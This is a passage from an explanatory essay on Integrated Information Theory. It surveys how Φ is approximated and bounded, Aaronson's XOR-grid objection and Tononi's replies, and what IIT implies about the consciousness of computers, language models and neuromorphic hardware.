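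$$\varphi^{2.5} = \min(\varphi_{\text{effect}},\ \varphi_{\text{cause}}).$$

In the swap circuit, A's next value is certain if B's present value is known. With noise in place of B it has a probability of 1/2, which costs log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The past works the same way, so φ2.5 = 1. In the copy circuit, A keeps its own value and noise from B makes no difference, so φ2.5 = 0. (The formula printed in Tegmark's paper takes only A's present state as known, and it would give zero for the swap circuit too. His own worked example uses the state of the whole system, as here.)

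Of the two remaining variants, Φ2.5′ uses noise with realistic frequencies, so it also works for continuous quantities such as voltages. The other, Φ2.5″, uses fitted matrices instead of noise.

### Two shortcuts

These formulas still need the full transition matrix. To avoid it, Tegmark builds on an idea of Barrett and Seth and assumes that the variables follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the many-variable form of the bell curve. A table of covariances, which record how strongly each pair of variables varies together, then contains everything needed. For ten variables, measured now and one step later, this table has 20 × 20 = 400 entries. The time needed to evaluate one cut grows only as b³, and φ^M becomes

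$$\varphi^M = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{|\hat\Sigma_A|\,|\hat\Sigma_B|}{|\Sigma|}.$$

Σ describes the errors when one predicts the next state from the whole system, and the two terms above it describe the errors when one predicts each part from itself. The bars stand for determinants, which for a single variable are just the variance. For example, if each of two voltages moves to half of the other's present value, plus independent noise with a variance of 1, then predicting from the whole leaves only the noise as error. Neither voltage helps to predict its own next value, so the error there is its full variance, which is 4/3. This gives φ^M = ½ log₂(4/3 × 4/3) ≈ 0.42 bits.

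The Gaussian shortcut is limited because Gaussian variables can influence each other only linearly. For example, the output of an XOR gate with two random inputs depends entirely on those inputs but is not correlated with either one, so a table of covariances shows no connection. The shortcut suits smooth brain recordings better than logic gates, and the firing of individual neurons is often not Gaussian.

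The second shortcut reduces the number of cuts to check. Tegmark treats the variables as a network in which each link has a strength, and deletes every link weaker than some threshold. He adjusts the threshold until the largest connected piece contains about half of the variables. He uses the division between that piece and the rest as his estimate of the cruelest cut, and calculates φ only there. The method is fast because a computer can find the connected pieces of a network without trying every possible division. It can overestimate Φ but never underestimate it, because Φ is the minimum φ across all cuts.

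Tegmark tested this on 7,000 random 16 × 16 matrices by comparing the estimate of Φ^M with the exact minimum over all equal cuts. The method found the exact minimum 95% of the time when the largest φ was more than twice the smallest, and 99.96% of the time when it was more than three times the smallest. When the φ values were closer together, the median overestimate was up to 15%.

The test was fairly easy because the systems were small, the noise in each variable was independent, and Tegmark built many of the matrices from two weakly linked halves. If IIT is right, a conscious brain has no such obvious weak point, so the method is least exact for systems like it. Still, an error of 15% is acceptable when the answer would otherwise be infeasible to compute.

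Other researchers have found more ways to search for the cut. *Measuring Integrated Information* describes Toker and Sommer's method, which uses standard techniques for finding clusters in networks to propose a few promising cuts and then compares only those. It works for hundreds of nodes. Hidaka and Oizumi found an efficient way to locate the cut with the least mutual information at a single instant. If the parts are fixed, this is the quantity Tegmark used in his first paper, but it is not the one used in φ^M or IIT.

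### Do the substitutes measure the same thing?

Krohn and Ostwald (2016), in *Computing Integrated Information*, object that Tegmark's Φ is not the Φ of IIT 3.0. His Φ is the smallest φ over all cuts, which is closer to what IIT calculates for a single subset of units. IIT's Φ depends on how a cut changes the causes and effects of all the subsets together.

Krohn and Ostwald illustrate this with a slightly simplified version of Φ and three logic gates, an OR, an AND and an XOR, in a particular state. Six of the seven subsets of gates have irreducible causes and effects, with φ values that add up to 1.67. The least damaging cut blocks the XOR gate's influence on the other two gates. After this cut, only two of the six subsets still have irreducible causes and effects, and their φ values add up to 0.33, so Φ is 1.33. Tegmark's shortcuts avoid this calculation by measuring something else.

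A substitute could still be useful if it rose and fell with Φ. Nilsen and colleagues tested this on about 2,000 randomly wired networks of three to six units, which are small enough for Φ, as defined in version 3.0 of the theory, to be calculated exactly. Approximations that skip part of the official search had correlations above 0.95 with Φ but saved little time. Measures that need less computation had weaker correlations. The highest Φ that a network reached in any state had a correlation of 0.72 with how hard its activity was to compress, and 0.83 with the number of states it could reach.

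The second of these figures calls for caution because counting reachable states does not measure integration. Two bits that hold their values can be in all four states, yet their Φ is zero. Nilsen and colleagues conclude that such measures can identify networks with low Φ but not those with high Φ, and they don't know whether the results extend to larger systems.

The substitutes also give conflicting results. In *Measuring Integrated Information*, Mediano, Seth and Barrett compared six measures on eight-node networks with Gaussian noise. All six were lowest for the fully connected network. But four were highest for a one-way ring and the other two for a more complicated network, and no two measures agreed throughout the study.

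One of the six is equivalent to φ^M for systems whose statistics stay constant. It mostly reflected how correlated the noise was and responded little to the strength of the connections, so the coin-toss objection matters in practice. Three measures behaved more sensibly, rising with the strength of the connections and generally falling as the noise became more correlated. Tegmark had considered one of these, which measures the information lost by wrongly assuming that the parts are separate, but left it out of his final six.

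### Upper bounds

Another approach is to keep IIT's definition and work out how large its values can get. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi prove that in IIT 4.0, a subset of units cannot have a φ greater than the number of possible connections between it and the units it affects. Three units that affect four others, for example, have a φ of at most 12. The limits for all subsets of N units add up to N²·2^N/2, or 51,200 for ten units.

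No system with more than one unit can reach this total, because the whole and its parts cannot all have the maximum φ at once. For example, if each unit fully determines its own next state, every unit has a φ of 1, but every larger subset has an effect-side φ of 0 because it adds nothing. For certain symmetrical systems, the proofs also reduce the search for the best partition to a few candidates. These bounds can show that a network's Φ must be small, but a high upper bound does not show that a brain's Φ is close to it.

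### Uncomputable, undefined or false

The difficulty of computing Φ does not show that IIT is wrong. Physicists cannot solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for most molecules, but they trust the theory because approximations and special cases agree with experiment. Φ could likewise be a real property of a brain even if nobody can calculate it. Φ is even easy to find for some networks. If influence cannot travel from every unit to every other, directly or through intermediaries, the Φ of the whole network is zero, and a computer can check the connections quickly for millions of units.

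In *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, Barrett and Mediano (2019) raise a more serious objection than computing time. They argue that Φ has no definite value for many physical systems. If so, it cannot be identical to the amount of consciousness in those systems.

Part of their argument concerns the earth mover's distance, which requires a distance between any two states. For bits, one can count flips, but suppose that two units each have the levels 0, 1 and 2. Adding up the changes makes the states (1,1) and (2,0) equally far from (0,0), while counting only the largest change makes (2,0) twice as far as (1,1). IIT 3.0 gives no rule for choosing between these distances. IIT 4.0 avoids the problem because it compares the probabilities of a single state, which requires no distance between states.

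The problem of memory is harder to avoid. Barrett and Mediano imagine a quantity that goes up or down by one at random at each step, and an observer who records only whether it is above some threshold. The chance that it will still be above the threshold at the next step depends on how far above it is now, which the observer has not recorded. Because the quantity has no upper or lower limit, there is no natural way to average over its possible values.

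Tegmark points out that including past states in the description of the present state can restore the missing information. This works if the memory is finite, but not for this example. IIT takes the maximum Φ over all possible levels of description, so the final Φ is undefined if any level lacks a defined value.

Measures such as φ^M largely avoid these problems by using the frequencies that an observer records. This makes them usable, but their results depend on what the system happened to do during the observation. According to IIT, consciousness depends on what the system could do, whether or not anyone observes it. These measures therefore lack the feature that was supposed to make Φ a property of the system itself.

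### What brain studies measure instead

To test unresponsive patients for consciousness, doctors use the perturbational complexity index, which measures how hard the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is to compress. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi call such tests "crude proxies" for integrated information but consider them the most accurate tests of consciousness available for these patients.

A few researchers have applied the official formula to small pieces of brain. *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep* uses PyPhi and IIT 4.0 to calculate Φ for each state of a local circuit, then averages these values over time. The average fell during NREM sleep, as IIT would lead us to expect. But the Φ of a small circuit does not give the Φ of the whole brain, and under IIT's exclusion postulate the circuit has no consciousness of its own if it is part of a larger, more integrated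 system.

In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a large collaboration of neuroscientists, published a test of IIT against the rival global neuronal workspace theory, which links consciousness to the broadcasting of information across the brain. Supporters of both theories had agreed on the predictions in advance. The researchers recorded brain activity while people looked at images, but did not try to calculate Φ. They did not find the lasting synchrony between areas at the back of the cortex that IIT's supporters had predicted. This result counts against IIT's account of how consciousness arises in the brain, but it does not directly test the formula for Φ, because the prediction also relied on assumptions about how integration would show up in the recordings.

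## Whether Φ tracks consciousness in circuits and computers

Even if someone could compute Φ instantly for any system, it would still be unclear whether a high value means the system is conscious. Aaronson discussed this problem in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*, his answer to Tegmark's request for a calculation.

Aaronson judges IIT by whether it solves what he calls the "pretty-hard problem" of identifying which physical systems are conscious, in agreement with common sense wherever common sense is clear. For example, people are conscious, and rocks and DVD players are not. He thinks these clear cases are the only test available, because no instrument detects consciousness. He does not expect IIT to explain why anything has experiences at all, which philosophers call the hard problem of consciousness.

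### A circuit with an enormous Φ

Aaronson's counterexample has n units, each holding a whole number from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime much larger than n. At each step, the circuit treats the n numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and replaces them with the polynomial's values at n different points. The grid of multipliers that does this is called a Vandermonde matrix.

The smallest case shows why Φ is high. With p = 5, two units hold a and b, and their next values are a + b and a + 2b (keeping only the remainder after dividing by 5). If b is fixed and a is random, the second unit's next value is equally likely to be any of the five numbers, so the first unit's influence on it is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. The influence in the other direction is the same. Aaronson's version of Φ adds the two, which gives 4.64 bits, the most that two such units can exchange. In larger circuits too, every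 cut severs as much influence as a cut of that size can.

All the cuts therefore tie once their sizes are taken into account, which leaves Φ undefined. To break the tie, Aaronson keeps only half of the rows of the matrix and uses each one twice. An even split is then the cruelest cut, and

$$\Phi = \frac{n}{2}\log_2 p ,$$

which is half of all the information the circuit can hold. He calls the change an "ironic little hack", because he obtained a large, definite Φ by making the circuit less integrated. With 10¹⁴ units, which he thinks existing computers could manage, Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain.

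Yet the circuit only evaluates a polynomial. The Reed–Solomon code, which protects CDs and DVDs against errors, relies on the same operation. Tegmark had looked to error-correcting codes as a way for matter to integrate a lot of information. Aaronson uses them to show that a system can easily integrate information without having any intelligence.

A real logic gate connects to only a few others, while each unit here depends on all of them. Aaronson addresses this difference with an expander graph, a network in which every group of k gates feeds into noticeably more than k others (until there are none left to reach), even if each gate has only three wires. Wiring the gates at random usually produces one. The circuit also runs in one direction, from input to output, and IIT gives such systems a Φ of zero. Aaronson replies that the output can be repeatedly fed back in as the next input. He expects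 this to leave the integrated information unchanged, but he does not recalculate it with version 3.0 of the theory.

Computer scientists had overestimated how large a circuit integration requires before. In the 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that any function that mixes its inputs thoroughly needs a fairly large circuit. He later refuted this himself by finding networks that mix their inputs thoroughly and grow only in proportion to the number of inputs.

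Aaronson denies only that a large Φ is enough for consciousness. He accepts that it may be necessary, and that looking for high integration may be a good way to find the brain regions involved in consciousness.

### Tononi accepts the conclusion

Tononi agreed that a large expander of XOR gates would be conscious, and added that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be. Aaronson calculates that a grid of n gates has a Φ of about √n because, as with Tegmark's magnet, a straight cut through the middle crosses only about √n links. A grid of a trillion gates would therefore have a Φ of about a million. If the gates form a single line, only one link joins the two halves however long the line is, so Φ stays tiny.

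Tononi's reply is strongest as an argument about method. He says a theory of consciousness should explain the cases people can check, namely their own experiences and brains. If it does, they should trust it about cases they cannot check, even when the result is surprising. He gives four arguments for trusting IIT about the grid.

He first rejects common sense as a test, since for centuries it seemed obvious that the Sun circled the Earth. Aaronson answers that clear cases fix what a word means, so a good definition has to get them right, even if it surprises us about hard cases. In the same way, we would reject a new thermometer if it showed that boiling water is colder than ice.

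Adam McKenty, a reader of the blog, pointed out that people can feel heat in many objects but can observe consciousness directly only in themselves. Someone who knew heat only from an electric kettle might conclude that a frying pan could never be hot, because it has no plug. Aaronson agreed, and said his test is really about the observable signs of consciousness, such as intelligence. This weakens his case somewhat, because IIT denies that intelligence is a reliable sign.

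Aaronson put the objection better a month later, in reply to Virgil Griffith, who had just finished a doctorate under Christof Koch, a neuroscientist and prominent supporter of IIT. Griffith compared IIT to the Kelvin scale, on which even very cold things contain some heat. Aaronson replied that he could accept a little consciousness everywhere, but objected that IIT assigns far more consciousness to a grid of gates than to a person, and almost none to the same gates arranged in a line, as if an ice cube were hotter than the Sun and a popsicle colder. Griffith agreed that Φ could at most be a necessary condition for consciousness.

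It is also unclear what it means to be "more" conscious. A contributor to Scientific American's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"* notes that a grid with ten times a person's Φ would presumably not have ten times as many experiences, or hear sounds ten times as loud.

Tononi's second argument is that Φ follows from the postulates, which rest on undeniable features of experience. Aaronson objects that the derivation is missing, and asks why the formula keeps changing if the postulates determine it. IIT's supporters can answer that they are still working out what the postulates imply, but then it is too early to trust the formula over a strong intuition about the grid.

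### The cerebellum

Tononi's third argument is that IIT explains known facts about the brain. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, yet removing it hardly affects a person's consciousness. IIT can explain this because the cerebellum consists of many modules with few connections between them, and so should have a low Φ.

Aaronson considers this inconsistent. Tononi is careful to say only that "our" consciousness does not depend on the cerebellum, since the cerebellum might have a separate consciousness that it cannot report. Aaronson replies that the cerebellum's low Φ supports IIT only if we can infer that it has no consciousness at all. Anyone who allows that inference should also count the high Φ of a seemingly unconscious grid as evidence against IIT. He adds that he would sooner believe in a conscious cerebellum than in a conscious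 mesh of XOR gates.

Another reader, Matt, offered a partial defence. He argued that IIT is supposed to predict which parts of a brain belong to the consciousness that can speak about itself, and that surgery and brain injuries test this prediction without anyone having to guess what the cerebellum feels. This seems right, so the cerebellum does count as evidence for IIT, but only about where the borders of human consciousness lie. It cannot show that a high Φ produces consciousness in something that isn't a brain.

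### Walls, ropes and the feeling of space

In the title of his essay, Tononi tells Aaronson to "stare at a blank wall". He argues that seeing even a blank wall is a rich experience, because a person sees a huge number of locations at once, each to the left or right of others, above or below them, nearer or farther away. In his view, something physical must produce these relations, and a grid has the right structure to do so. On this view, a grid creates the experience of space for itself rather than representing space for an outside observer.

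Aaronson asks why the same reasoning doesn't apply to a rope. The points along a rope also have an order and distances between them, but a line of gates has almost no Φ. If the answer is that a line isn't integrated enough, then the argument relies on Φ itself, and the experience of the wall adds no independent support. A line's Φ by this measure is small but not zero, though, so IIT could still allow it some experience. A reader named Will suggested a better reason for the difference: many brain areas linked to consciousness resemble flat grids, while there may be no evidence that line-shaped areas play a similar role.

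IIT researchers have since developed the argument about space. Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021), in *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, argue that science should explain how an experience feels as well as what the brain does, using how space feels extended as their example. Grasso and colleagues built two model networks that do the same job of fixing gaze on a target. One is a grid with links between neighbouring units, and the other is a "map" without those links. Only the grid has a cause-effect structure that resembles extended space.

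This work gives IIT a more definite account of why a grid-like part of the cortex might produce the experience of space. However, it starts with people, who are known to have that experience, and looks for a matching structure. It does not show that the structure alone is enough to produce the experience, so it does not answer Aaronson's objection to the isolated grid.

### Tegmark's position on sufficiency

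In the 2015 paper, Tegmark treats integration as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, so he is not committed to saying that a grid is conscious. The 2016 paper cites Aaronson's objection in a note. Tegmark is less careful in the *New Scientist* article, where he says that a highly integrated part of a superintelligent computer "will indeed be conscious". He offers this as IIT's answer and raises no objection to it.

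Aaronson's grid is still a problem for Tegmark's project. A large grid of XOR gates can store and process a lot of information, can run with little outside influence, and does not divide into nearly independent parts. It therefore appears to meet all four of Tegmark's conditions for conscious matter. If it isn't conscious, there must be at least one more condition that he hasn't identified.

Aaronson (2019), in *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, lists some candidate correlates, including intelligent behaviour and unpredictability to outsiders. He also concludes that no theory will succeed if it says that enough complexity or interconnection produces consciousness.

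### Why IIT gives computers so little Φ

IIT attributes substantial consciousness to grids but very little to digital computers. Tononi and Koch (2014) write in *Consciousness* that a digital computer that behaved exactly as we do, and even ran a faithful simulation of a human brain, "would experience next to nothing".

IIT calculates Φ for physical parts such as gates and wires, and ignores the software. Tononi told Aaronson that the Vandermonde matrix has no Φ, and that only a circuit that applies it does. Aaronson sees some sense in this rule, because one can describe the same computation in terms of electrons, transistors, machine instructions or Python code, and Φ would probably differ for each description. But the reader Alexander Vlasov noticed that the rule has a strange consequence. A large grid of XOR gates could be highly conscious while an exact simulation of that grid on a laptop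 is not.

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) worked through an example in which a computer simulates a target network of four on-off units. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) describe the details in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*. The computer has 117 units, including registers that hold the simulated state, a stored program that encodes the target's transition matrix, a component that looks up the next state, and a clock. It needs eight updates to simulate each step of the target, but it goes through the same sequence of states as the target forever.

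| | Target | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates per simulated step | 1 | 8 |
| Conscious wholes according to IIT | 1 | 24 |
| Φ | High for its size | At most 6 for each whole |

The computer as a whole has zero integration and splits into 24 small groups, each of which IIT counts as a separate, very simple consciousness. Grouping its units into larger components does not reproduce the target's structure either. When the researchers replaced the target with a network that follows a different rule, the target's cause-effect structure changed substantially, while the computer's stayed simple and much the same. They argue that a larger computer of this design could simulate any system without becoming more integrated.

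Marshall and colleagues attribute the result to the bottlenecks through which conventional computers pass their signals. Sparse wiring alone cannot explain it, since expanders and grids are sparse too. One-way influence would also be enough to produce it. For instance, if a clock drives the registers but receives nothing back from them, the whole cannot be integrated.

The example shows what IIT implies about a small computer, and the researchers calculated its values rather than estimating them. But it assumes that IIT is true. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on function could take the same values as a reason to reject the theory.

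### Substrate independence

Tegmark partly sympathizes with that critic. He has long held that consciousness is how information feels when it is processed in certain complex ways. On this view, consciousness is substrate-independent, meaning it depends on the pattern of processing and not on the material. He compares it to a wave, which obeys the same equation in any liquid. He writes that a character in a computer game couldn't tell whether she was running on a Mac or a PC, and that if she were complex enough to be conscious, only the abstract information processing would matter.

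Under IIT, too, consciousness does not depend on the material. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) states that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are. The disagreement is about the game character, who under IIT would not be conscious on a Mac or a PC, however complex the program, because the relevant pattern is the chip's wiring.

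Tegmark never quite chooses between these views. He accepts IIT's conclusion that feed-forward systems are unconscious even when they behave like people, and wrote in 2014 that many deep learning systems were feed-forward. His 2015 table has a question mark for computers under "information integrated", which fits his statement that the answer depends on the computer. He does not say whether to look for integration in the hardware or the program.

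Aaronson puts advanced AI among the hard cases, where common sense gives no clear answer and a good theory would be most useful. He is sure that Microsoft Word is not conscious, but allows that a Word macro that passed the Turing test might be. In his 2016 talk *Can computers become conscious?*, he argued that anyone who denies consciousness to such a machine must say what relevant property the brain has and the machine lacks. Unlike many sceptics, IIT does name one, high Φ, but to Aaronson it looks like an unimportant engineering detail. Even if high Φ were necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, a brain simulated on a grid of gates might be conscious, while the same brain simulated by a machine with a one-dimensional tape could not be. He said that he could accept this if IIT's other successes forced him to, but that they don't.

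### The unfolding argument

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues turned the gap between structure and behaviour into an objection to IIT as a scientific theory, called the unfolding argument. The argument starts by "unfolding" a network with feedback, which means making a copy of it for every time step and letting each copy feed only the next. In the swap circuit, for example, two bits exchange values at each step. Unfolding three steps takes four pairs of bits in a row, with each pair passing its values, crossed over, to the next. The last pair ends up with the values the swap circuit would have after three steps, but Φ is zero because influence runs only one way.

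In principle, a brain could be unfolded in the same way for any limited period, though the result would be enormous. The unfolded copy would answer every question as the original does, including questions about its experiences. According to IIT, only the original would be conscious. Yet researchers learn about other people's consciousness from their words and behavior, which would be identical in the two cases. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories like IIT are either false or outside the scope of science.

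*Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) presents a version that needs no extra units. It changes only which pattern of bits stands for which state. The swap circuit is small enough to show this in full:

| Swap circuit: now | Next | Same state relabelled: now | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 11 | 11 | 01 | 01 |
| 01 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
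| 10 | 01 | 11 | 10 |

The two right-hand columns describe the one-way XOR circuit, in which B becomes the XOR of A and B. Its states follow one another in exactly the same pattern as the swap circuit's, but its Φ is zero under IIT.

Supporters of IIT reply that the relabelled circuit has different wiring, and the theory is about wiring. Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues objected that the unfolding argument assumes that only inputs and outputs matter. Marshall and colleagues say researchers should instead test IIT on healthy adults, whose reports they have good reason to trust, and then extend it to systems whose reports they can't take at face value.

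This is a reasonable answer to the charge that IIT is untestable, since IIT makes predictions about which human brain regions and states support consciousness. But it doesn't help anyone decide whether a brain and its unfolded copy differ in consciousness. There is a similar problem with one of IIT's most distinctive predictions, that silent neurons contribute to experience if they could fire and stop contributing if something disables them. If the neurons were going to stay silent anyway, disabling them changes nothing in the rest of the brain, including the part that reports the experience.

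Functionalists, who hold that consciousness depends on what a system's states do, need not accept the unfolded brain as conscious either. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) consider their earlier definition of a system's functional states, based on its complete input-output behaviour, incomplete because it treats a brain, its unfolded copy and a huge table of stored answers as equivalent. Their new criterion also includes how the internal parts respond when someone interferes with them. If consciousness depends on this structure, any simulation that physically has it is conscious, and anyone who disagrees must say what the simulation lacks.

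Findlay and colleagues say their computer lacks an integrated whole. But a functionalist could point out that flipping one of the four bits that hold its simulated state changes later states just as it would in the target system. Both sides agree that internal structure matters, but they disagree about whether it must exist directly between the physical units, as IIT requires, or whether a program can provide it through a longer chain of causes.

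### Language models and neuromorphic chips

According to IIT, whether a language model is conscious depends on the chips that run it, so even an exact Φ calculated from the model's network diagram or internal activity would not settle the question. Marshall and colleagues conclude that standard digital computers do not give rise to consciousness, however sophisticated their functions. This conclusion covers language models on conventional hardware, but the researchers extrapolated from the result for 117 units to vastly larger machines and did not calculate Φ for a modern AI chip.

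The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* notes that IIT ties consciousness to properties that are neither computational nor distinctively biological. The theory therefore allows for conscious machines of another kind. Koch, in *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?*, says that human-level consciousness will require neuromorphic computers, whose parts work in parallel and signal each other somewhat like neurons.

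Marshall and colleagues are more cautious. They propose to program a model of a neuromorphic computer to imitate a small target, as in the earlier experiment, and then compare the two cause-effect structures. The neuromorphic model might have almost no structure, a rich one unrelated to the target's, or a rich one that matches it. They have not yet computed Φ for such a machine, which is harder because neuromorphic designs lack the bottlenecks that kept the conventional computer's Φ low and made it easier to calculate. They plan to check only the most promising cuts and states, or to sample them at random and give a margin of error. They avoid existing substitutes for Φ because they think these have not been tested enough against the official measure.

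They also want to add controlled randomness to both systems, because they now consider it essential to IIT that a system have several possible next states. A perfectly reliable XOR gate has only one. If this requirement becomes part of the official measure, a grid of such gates, which Tononi accepted as conscious in 2014, could stop counting as conscious, though a grid of slightly noisy gates might still count.
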